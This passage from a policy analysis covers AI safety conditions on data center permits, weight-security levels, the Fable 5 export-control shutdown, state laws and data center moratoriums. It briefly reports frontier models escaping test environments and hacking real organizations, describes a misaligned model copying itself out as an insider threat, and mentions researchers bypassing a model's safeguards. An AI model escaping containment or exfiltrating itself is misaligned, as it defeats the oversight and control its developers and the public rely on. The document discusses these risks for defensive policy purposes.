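No government in the table can stop an operation just because it has listed a company. The NRC and the Australian minister can use their powers only on grounds set by statute. Officials also tend to check what they already understand, so ERCOT asks about generators and DCSA about classified files. Terms on protecting, testing or stopping AI models appear only in Biden's lease, the British shutdown clause and the Pentagon's planned purchasing standards. As far as is publicly known, none of these binds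 a company yet.

### What the operator can do, and what only its tenant can

If the 500 MW campus had to meet every duty that advocates have proposed, the operator and its tenant, the developer, would divide the work as shown in the table.

| Duty | What the operator can do | What only the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | Control the fences, doors and server halls | Decide which of its own engineers need to enter |
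| Staff vetting | Check technicians, guards and contractors | Check employees who can reach the weights from an office elsewhere |
| Power cutoff | Shut off the grid supply, generators and batteries | Save its work first, and stop the service at other sites |
| Customer records | Record who rents the halls and how much power they use | Record who uses the model, and for what |
| Protecting weights | Keep intruders away from the drives | Encrypt the weights, and limit and log copying |
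| Model testing | Let evaluators into the building | Give them the model |
| Model shutdown | Turn off the copies on the campus | Stop every copy it controls |

Events in the summer of 2026 showed how little the conditions in the operator's column might matter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations and websites (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). Even an operator with excellent guards would probably have noticed nothing, since nobody broke in and the traffic would have looked like a tenant's ordinary work. The federal guidance that followed in October is voluntary and addressed to developers. It recommends tighter technical controls on tests, independent auditors, and "shut down policies" for deciding when to take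 a model offline.

A government can narrow the gap by requiring the operator to accept only tenants that agree to certain terms, much as Biden's lease would have done. But the operator would then have to police the customer that pays for the whole campus, and it would be slow to evict that customer over a late test report. It would work better if the developer signed the agreement too. The problem largely disappears when one company is both operator and developer, as Google is at many of its own data centers. It gets worse when a cloud company rents the halls and resells the computing, because the operator may then not know who the developer is.

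In July 2026, NIST published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which treats security at shared sites as the joint responsibility of operators, tenants and model owners. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), notes that the draft gives more attention to what operators should do. But it leaves to a related initiative the site perimeter, the power and cooling systems, and personnel, which are the things an operator controls most completely. The draft is also voluntary, though Wiley points out that earlier NIST publications became requirements in federal contracts.

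### Five security levels for model weights

A permit that required only "strong security" would be hard to enforce. RAND (2024), a research organization, interviewed 32 experts and defined five more precise levels of security, based on the kind of attacker a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
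| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that resists copying, sweeps for unauthorized devices |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model is running, vetting of investors |
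| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top secret intelligence |

The limit on outgoing data shows how a building's hardware can protect a model. If the weights fill two terabytes and the outgoing link carries one megabyte a second, copying them would take about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. The model's text answers are much smaller than the weights. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure. Some called it very useful, and others said it would not work and would badly hamper legitimate use. They agreed much more about the lower security levels.

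RAND also warns that an attacker can steal a less secure copy, so a lease that required SL4 at the campus would need a matching duty on the developer to protect the other copies. The levels address theft, so even a model secured at SL5 could deceive its users or help one of them commit a crime.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and expected companies to need help from the national security agencies. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, later called for a national effort in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. A nonprofit, the SL5 Task Force, has since started on the engineering with help from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, and wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), the task force's first draft, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as construction and specialized hardware.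 The buildings would follow part of the standard the US government uses for rooms holding its most sensitive intelligence, including shielding against stray electronic signals.

Thiergart and colleagues say that companies can't add these security features on short notice, which is probably the best argument for attaching security terms to a building. If the campus operator builds without planning for them, a developer that later trains a very dangerous model there may have nowhere secure to keep it. A lease or permit comes early enough to ask for them.

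But the design would restrict the developer's business. The network would have no outside connections, so a model could do research for the company but couldn't serve the public. Each set of protected weights would stay in one facility, and large transfers would be made on encrypted drives, which might rule out training one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough against a foreign intelligence service. They list a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but leave specific defenses against it for later versions.

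Like model weights, the research know-how behind the models is worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five more security levels for protecting it. A thief could sometimes learn this know-how from a short conversation, which conditions on a data center would do little to prevent.

### Standards that were not written for AI training

An official drafting a permit might use an established security standard instead. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026) compares the most common ones with what an AI training site needs. The standards it covers include several NIST frameworks, the international standard ISO 27001, and SOC 2, an audit that many data centers already undergo. The paper concludes that these standards work well for ordinary computing but have six important gaps when companies apply them to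 AI training.

One gap in the standards is traffic inside the data center. Ordinary security concentrates on data entering and leaving a building, but thousands of AI chips mostly send data to one another, at speeds that make inspection difficult. Another gap is the management network that administrators use to control servers remotely, since an intruder who takes it over could spread across the whole cluster. The standards also don't cover checkpoints well enough. Each checkpoint is both a backup and a portable copy of the partly trained model, so a company that guards the finished weights but treats checkpoints as routine backups leaves a copy exposed. The other gaps involve chip and firmware suppliers, attack detection, and signals that leak from equipment.

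A condition requiring SOC 2 would therefore look strict but miss much of the danger. The foundation recommends starting from NIST's existing controls and adding rules for AI, as the SL5 draft does. The foundation's analysis covers only sites with one owner and one tenant, and it warns that other arrangements are more complicated. A regulator has no finished standard to cite for a landlord and tenant sharing a campus.

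### What happened when the government stopped a model

In June 2026 the United States brought about something close to a model shutdown using export controls, not any power over data centers. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

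Conditions on one data center don't affect copies of a model running elsewhere. The order worked quickly because it went to the developer. Fable 5 was also available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services, so an order to close one campus would have left it running almost everywhere. Most leading American models run on servers in the United States, and foreign users reach them without holding the weights (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Washington can therefore cut off a hospital in Sydney, but Australia has no comparable power over a model running in Virginia. A thief who had the weights would ignore the order, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published them (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

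Customers lost two models in June but could still use Anthropic's others, which is far less disruptive than closing a building that also hosts hospital records. Hospitals might still suffer if their software depended on the missing model. A developer could prepare by keeping an older model ready as a substitute and testing the switch. Anthropic has done a version of this since Fable 5 returned, passing requests that its safeguards block to an older model. The operator of a data center campus couldn't arrange any of this because it doesn't know who uses the model. Even the developer may not know if the hospital bought its software from another company.

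The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including one from a Chinese rival, could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could write the one piece of attack code in the researchers' report. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic has an interest in its version, but that version is more detailed. If Anthropic's version is right, a false alarm took Fable 5 away from its users for about two and a half weeks.

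The two sides had no agreed way to settle the matter. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how hard it is to find. An agreed scale would help in cases like this, but probably not with a model that misbehaved in a way nobody had thought to score.

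**Misuse.** Attackers would target a shutdown mechanism for the same reason they targeted wiretap systems. Requiring two people to authorize a shutdown would help, and the SL5 draft has a similar rule for critical operations on the most sensitive models. But an attacker might instead use a convincing fake report to get officials to order a shutdown.

Governments can also misuse this power. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that the order came months after Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon, while the two were still in court. The timing is weak evidence of retaliation, since Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to act. The procedure is more worrying, because an official who did want to punish a company could use it too. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to S&P Global (2026), the undersecretary in charge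 of export controls told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that no such review was required.

### Rules that bind the developer directly

Export controls applied to the right company, but they are an odd tool for safety. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, Fable 5 would have stayed available to Americans, however dangerous it was. The order also did not stop the company's American employees from using the model internally.

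The legal basis is also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter, a 2018 law on emerging technologies and an existing export regulation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the authority plausible. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog is more doubtful, partly because the order controlled access to the models themselves and the government had previously said that potential access alone is not a release of technology. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarizing Rozenshtein, stresses that even if the order was lawful, the government has published no standard for when to issue the next one. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a clear and fair process.

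State laws are better suited to routine oversight. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The theft of weights counts as such an incident only if someone dies or is injured, so a developer could lose its best model to a foreign state without having to report it to California. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws rely on disclosure, audits and fines, and none is known to let an official switch off a model.

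Outside evaluators can see more than they could learn from a published document. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in November, and it can also ask them to delay publication. Unlike the NRC's resident inspectors, these evaluators are there only because the company agreed to it. They also have a lot of data to monitor. Johnson reports that METR's president told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, because there is too much data for people to read.

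### What site conditions would add

Even with good rules for developers, conditions on the data center would be useful in a few ways. The operator can build shielded halls and a power cutoff that covers the generators, which a developer can't install in someone else's building. The operator can also cut the power if the developer refuses an order or has lost control of its systems. That might be enough to stop a training run that exists at only one site.

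Customer records could help regulators find developers they don't know about. The main AI safety duties in California and New York apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A new company with rich investors, or a foreign one renting through a subsidiary, might train a powerful model before it earned that much. The data center operator would almost certainly know that such a customer was using hundreds of megawatts. A state could require operators to report very large tenants, which would be a small burden and would not require them to understand AI.

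The operator could also help verify a developer's claims. If a regulator ordered a pause in training, the campus's power meters would show whether the chips were idle. If the chips were still running, the developer could say they were now serving customers, and the regulator would need someone with access to the developer's records to check.

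## Who wants the conditions, who resists them, and whether they last

A duty to vet staff or install a power cutoff achieves nothing if companies turn down the privilege that comes with it. Their choice is mostly a matter of money. A company should accept a condition when:

value of the time saved > cost of complying + expected cost of later demands

The cost of accepting the conditions includes the risk that officials will demand more once the buildings are up, or use a shutdown power more freely than they promised. The expected cost of each is its probability multiplied by what it would cost if it happened.

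### What a year is worth

The most valuable thing a government can offer a data center is an earlier opening date. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100 MW AI site in the United States about $543 million. That is more than the site would lose if its electricity price doubled. Scaling the estimate up to a 1 GW site suggests a loss of about $5.4 billion, but this is a rough extrapolation, and the researchers trust their model's trends more than its exact figures.

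Nobody has published a price for a full set of AI safety conditions. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW site costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, so if complying cost $1 billion over the life of the site, the conditions would add about six weeks' worth of costs.

Suppose also that the company sees a 20% chance that officials will one day halt the site for six months. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that an AI cloud business earns $10 billion to $12 billion in revenue a year per gigawatt. A six-month halt would therefore lose about $5.5 billion, for an expected cost of $1.1 billion. Including that, accepting the conditions costs $2.1 billion and saves $5.4 billion, so the company signs. It would refuse only if it thought a halt was at least 80% likely.

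The answer changes quickly when the company has somewhere else to go.

| What changes | Value of the time saved | Cost of accepting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5.4 billion | $2.1 billion | Accept |
| The site can run on its own power for the extra year | About $0.3 billion | $2.1 billion | Refuse |
| A rival state with no conditions could open the site three months later | $1.8 billion | $2.1 billion | Refuse |
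| The United Arab Emirates could open it two months sooner | None | $2.1 billion | Refuse |

If the company has its own power plant, it opens on time without the grid, so an earlier connection saves it only the extra cost of generating electricity on site. Rabobank puts on-site power at $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, against $90 to $95 from the grid. On Epoch AI's assumptions about how hard such a site runs, the difference is roughly $0.3 billion a year. But if the grid connection would otherwise be ten years away, the total saving is about $2.8 billion and the company accepts the conditions. Large amounts of on-site power are also hard to get quickly, as Rabobank puts the wait for the biggest turbines at three to seven years.

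The company narrowly prefers the rival state, and only because it fears a halt. If the law limited any halt to a few days and promised a quick hearing, the expected cost of later demands might fall close to zero, and the company would pay $1 billion to save $1.8 billion. A state that wants a shutdown power can therefore make it much cheaper for the company to accept by specifying in law when the power ends. If a federal condition applied in every state, the company could not avoid it by choosing another state.

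Moving abroad is harder to rule out. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project takes about 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, and two to three years in most other countries. But their estimate leaves out possible delays from the war in Iran, and an 18-month delay would drop the Emirates from first to fourth in their ranking. Washington has also required licenses to export the most advanced chips to the Gulf, so it could ask for the same security terms there.

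These figures may be too low for a company that sells access to its own models. SemiAnalysis claims that such sales can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt. If so, the year saved would be worth far more and the six-month halt would cost far more, while fences and background checks would cost the same. The company would then care little about compliance costs and would argue almost entirely about who can order a halt.

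### Leverage after the site opens

A building permit stops giving the government leverage once the building is finished. The company no longer benefits from the time saved but still has the duties, so it gains by neglecting them if nobody can take anything back.

When a company needs a privilege every day, the government's leverage instead grows after the company has built. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon called this an "obsolescing bargain". A foreign investor has the upper hand until it builds its mine or factory, but then it cannot leave and the host government can ask for more. A data center full of chips is in the same position, since most of its $8.5 billion in yearly costs would continue if the power went off. This is why Governor Abbott's audit put such pressure on Texas projects that were waiting only for permission to switch on.

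Some electricity privileges already last beyond the connection date. In August 2026 PJM, which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, asked FERC for permission to cut power to certain new loads of 50 MW or more before it calls on customers it pays to use less, according to theCUBE Research, a technology research firm. Loads that open with their own secured generation by June 2027 would be exempt. A company could be required to keep meeting conditions to hold a later place in the order of cuts, but a legislature would have to add any AI security condition, since an energy regulator probably could not.

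States could also attach security conditions to tax breaks. By Carnegie's figures, losing the typical state incentives would cost a 1 GW site about $3.4 billion. Much of that probably comes from equipment exemptions, which a company needs again whenever it replaces its chips, so a state could check the company's security record each time.

If officials can revoke a privilege, companies will anticipate that they may use that power to demand more later. The power to revoke therefore gives the government leverage once a facility is open, but makes the privilege less attractive to companies beforehand. Limits on what officials may ask for at renewal would reduce that drawback.

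### What became of the CHIPS Act's conditions

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered companies $39 billion in grants and other aid to build chip factories in the United States. Congress barred recipients from expanding advanced chipmaking in China for ten years and from spending the money on share buybacks. In February 2023 the Commerce Department added that a company asking for more than $150 million had to plan for its workers' child care and share part of any unexpectedly high profits with the government.

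The *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein called this "everything-bagel liberalism", meaning that officials had added so many good causes to one program that it might fail at its main purpose. The criticism has some support, because the department did not finalize its first grant until September 2024, more than two years after the act passed.

Defenders of the program reply that the delay had other causes. The department had to hire a staff, examine each company's finances and negotiate payments tied to construction milestones. Many projects also faced federal environmental review until Congress exempted them in October 2024. Companies also started building before they received the money, as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC did in Arizona in 2021. These causes are hard to separate, but a child care plan is a small task compared with negotiating over billions of dollars, so the conditions were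 probably a minor part of the delay.

Only some of the conditions on Intel's grants lasted. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's unpaid grants into shares, taking about a tenth of the company for $8.9 billion. The new deal removed the profit-sharing term and the construction milestones, but the limits on buybacks and on expansion in certain countries, which Congress had written into the CHIPS Act, stayed in place.

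Intel's case is also an example of the "later demands" in the inequality. The company accepted terms from one president, and nine months later his successor used $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS grants to get a different deal. An AI developer considering a security condition in exchange for federal help would be sensible to allow for a similar change in terms.

Conditions that exist only because officials chose them have mostly been short-lived. Biden's lease terms lasted 190 days, and the FCC's ruling on network security lasted ten months.

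### A security program that expired

Conditions set by an act of Congress can also lapse if the act has an end date. CISA's security program for chemical plants began in 2007 under a temporary authority that Congress kept extending. That authority lapsed in 2023 because Senator Rand Paul objected to a quick vote on the next extension.

When its chemical security program lapsed, CISA could no longer inspect about 3,200 high-risk sites without their consent or check their workers' names against the terrorist watch list. Inspectors had found at least one security gap in more than a third of visits. The chemical industry's main trade association had asked Congress to renew the program, but two years after the lapse Congress still had not revived it.

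The companies supported the program but lost no money when it ended, so they had no urgent reason to fight for it. Reactor owners, by contrast, have a liability limit under the Price-Anderson Act that also comes up for renewal, and Congress extended it for 40 years in 2024. If Congress puts an end date on AI security duties, it should put the same date on the faster permits or tax breaks that go with them, so that the companies would have to ask for both to continue.

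### Who wants what in 2026

| Group | What it wants | Its likely view of AI safety conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Power and permits quickly | Some will accept clear rules in a statute; open-ended shutdown powers worry them most |
| Data center owners | Certainty about power, costs and dates | They will accept guards and cutoffs, but not responsibility for a tenant's model |
| Utilities | Reliable loads that pay for their own lines | They do not want to judge AI systems |
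| Security agencies | Protection against foreign theft, and access to the best models | They favor security terms, but not always the developer's own safety limits |
| Safety groups | Secure weights, outside testing and a way to stop a model | They want conditions that companies actually meet |
| Local opponents | Lower bills, clean water, quiet and the right to refuse | Many would rather have no data center than a well-guarded one |

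Security agencies and safety groups agree on protecting model weights, so that is the easiest condition to get. They disagree about limits on how the government itself may use a model, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

Safety groups and local opponents both want construction to be accountable to the public, but they use conditions differently. The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) aims to stop, slow and restrict data centers, and presents its rules on water, energy and air partly as ways to block unwelcome projects. A condition that no company can meet serves that purpose. But a safety group that wants outside evaluators inside the largest training sites needs those sites to exist and the companies to agree.

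### The November vote

Local opponents of data centers had by far the most success in 2026. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, 21 of them in Ohio. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts one result in the industry's favor. Four Ohio communities voted to ban data centers that use more than 25 MW and five others banned data centers entirely, so none of the nine could now host the 500 MW campus.

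The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of large industrial projects by 325 to 105. Greenwood (2026) reports in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* that the mayor, who opposed the measure, disputes that the vote was a simple referendum on data centers.

The issue's effect on the congressional elections is less certain. In DCD's *NBC exit poll*, 56% of voters called AI data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. But people readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it, and in an October NBC poll, only 3% ranked data centers as the country's most important issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. The magazine, which favors data centers, suspects this was because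 candidates of both parties had turned against them, so Democrats struggled to stand out on the issue.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favorable to the AI industry. That is weak evidence, since Republicans lost heavily for many reasons and most are friendlier to data centers than Democrats are. The local measures are better evidence because voters were deciding only about data centers. A Gallup survey in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community.

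Voters complained mainly about electricity bills, water and noise, so safety advocates should not count them as supporters of model testing. The vote still affects the bargain, because every local ban makes a guaranteed site more valuable. A government that could offer such a site would be able to ask for more in return, but offering it would anger more people.

Some popular remedies would weaken the lever. The bipartisan GRID Act would bar new data centers that need 20 MW or more from connecting to the grid, according to *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026). The bill's sponsors want to protect household bills. But if every large new site had to supply its own power, nobody could offer an earlier grid connection in exchange for meeting a security condition.

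### A halt until Congress acts

Senator Bernie Sanders would stop construction first and settle the conditions afterward. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would forbid anyone to start, continue or upgrade an AI data center until Congress passes laws that meet a long list of demands:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and do not threaten "the future of humanity".
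- Workers share in the gains from AI, and policies prevent job losses.
- New data centers do not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they create union jobs.
- Affected communities can approve or reject each project.

A law would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. The bill covers sites that develop or run AI models "at scale", as well as sites above 20 MW with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. The Energy Secretary could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance. To stop companies from building elsewhere, the Commerce Secretary would have to ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers in countries without comparable laws.

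The bill would take away the time saved from everyone at once. A one-year halt would cost each planned 1 GW site about $5.4 billion, so the whole industry would have a strong reason to press Congress for an AI safety law. No permit condition would put nearly as much pressure on the industry.

The moratorium also has large weaknesses. Existing data centers could keep running and training new models, so it would do little about the most dangerous systems in the near term. The bill contains no duty to protect model weights and no power to stop a model. Its demands are so broad that Congress might take years to agree on them, or might give up and repeal the moratorium, since one Congress cannot bind the next. The industry would lobby for repeal at least as hard as for a safety law, because repeal would cost it less.

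The bill has made little progress. It went to the Senate commerce committee, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists the House bill's last action as its referral to two committees that day. Both versions will lapse when the new Congress meets in January.

On November 17, a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged passage of a national data center moratorium (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). The Republican senator Josh Hawley has also called for a moratorium (Newsweek, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*, 2026). But President Trump could veto any bill. He wrote in August that communities should refuse data centers only if they want to end up "backwards and poor".

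Even if a moratorium passed, it might leave out AI safety. Frank Pallone, who may lead the House Energy and Commerce Committee next year, supports a national moratorium on AI data centers until they no longer harm the country's air and water or raise its power bills (Office of Frank Pallone, *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Congress could meet those conditions without passing any law about AI models.

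### Capture, incumbents and subsidies

Some critics worry that the bargain, if it worked, could lead to capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain rules designed for their own benefit. A company that gains $3.3 billion on one site, as in the example above, can spend heavily on lobbying to soften the terms. Officials may also have reason to go easy on these companies, since security agencies want them as suppliers.

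Published standards and evaluators whom the companies neither choose nor pay would reduce regulatory capture without ending it. But companies already receive faster permits and tax breaks with no AI safety duties attached, so leaving out the conditions would hardly make the government more independent.

Another worry is that conditions favor the biggest companies. If a basic security program costs $200 million regardless of the site's size, only a large company would take the offer, because opening a year sooner is worth about $109 million to a 20 MW site and $5.4 billion to a 1 GW one. Setting the threshold at 100 MW, where the year is worth $543 million, would spare most small firms. The government could also vet staff itself, and a developer that rents space could share the cost of the building's security with other tenants. The moratorium would be worse for newcomers, because it would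 protect companies that already own data centers from new competitors with sites of their own.

Safety conditions can also disguise a subsidy, if a developer collects public money for promising precautions that it was going to take anyway. The AI Now Institute's toolkit cites estimates that Texas lost more than $1 billion in tax revenue to data centers in 2025, and that the few states that have calculated their losses lose 52 to 70 cents on each dollar of sales tax exemption. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want more data centers in democracies, but they also advise against spending scarce public funds on such a lucrative industry.

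Their alternative is faster review for projects that meet set criteria. They suggest clean energy or grid investment, but security could also be a criterion. Faster review costs the public less than direct funding, though regulators still need enough staff to do it without cutting corners. To avoid rewarding empty promises, officials could set the standard above what most companies already do and check that each site meets it before opening.

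### Using critical status to override a town

The most serious worry is that a government will call data centers critical to build them where residents have refused. Critical status in the United States does not override zoning, but it gives an argument to anyone who wants Congress to override it. Federal land already offers a way to build without a town's consent, as an approval near Boulder City, Nevada, showed, though that approval has since been frozen.

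Critical infrastructure status can bring other privileges. The Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act, a House Republican's bill, could let companies that own data centers hold anti-drone weapons, including guns, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. Drones have struck data centers in the Gulf, so the danger is real, but residents who had voted against a data center campus would probably not want its owner to have these weapons.

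Supporters of a federal override can argue that one county should not be able to block something the whole country needs, and that Congress already limits local control over phone towers. They could add that an override is valuable enough for companies to accept very strict safety terms in return. That is true, but a campus, unlike a phone tower, can use as much electricity as a city, and a safety rule that arrived together with an unwanted campus would be easy for the next Congress to repeal.

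A government could keep the local veto and attach its conditions to tax breaks, federal loans or a state-authorized place in the grid queue. It would have less to offer companies, since none of these benefits would let them override a county's refusal. But residents would have no reason to oppose the security terms, and might ask for them.
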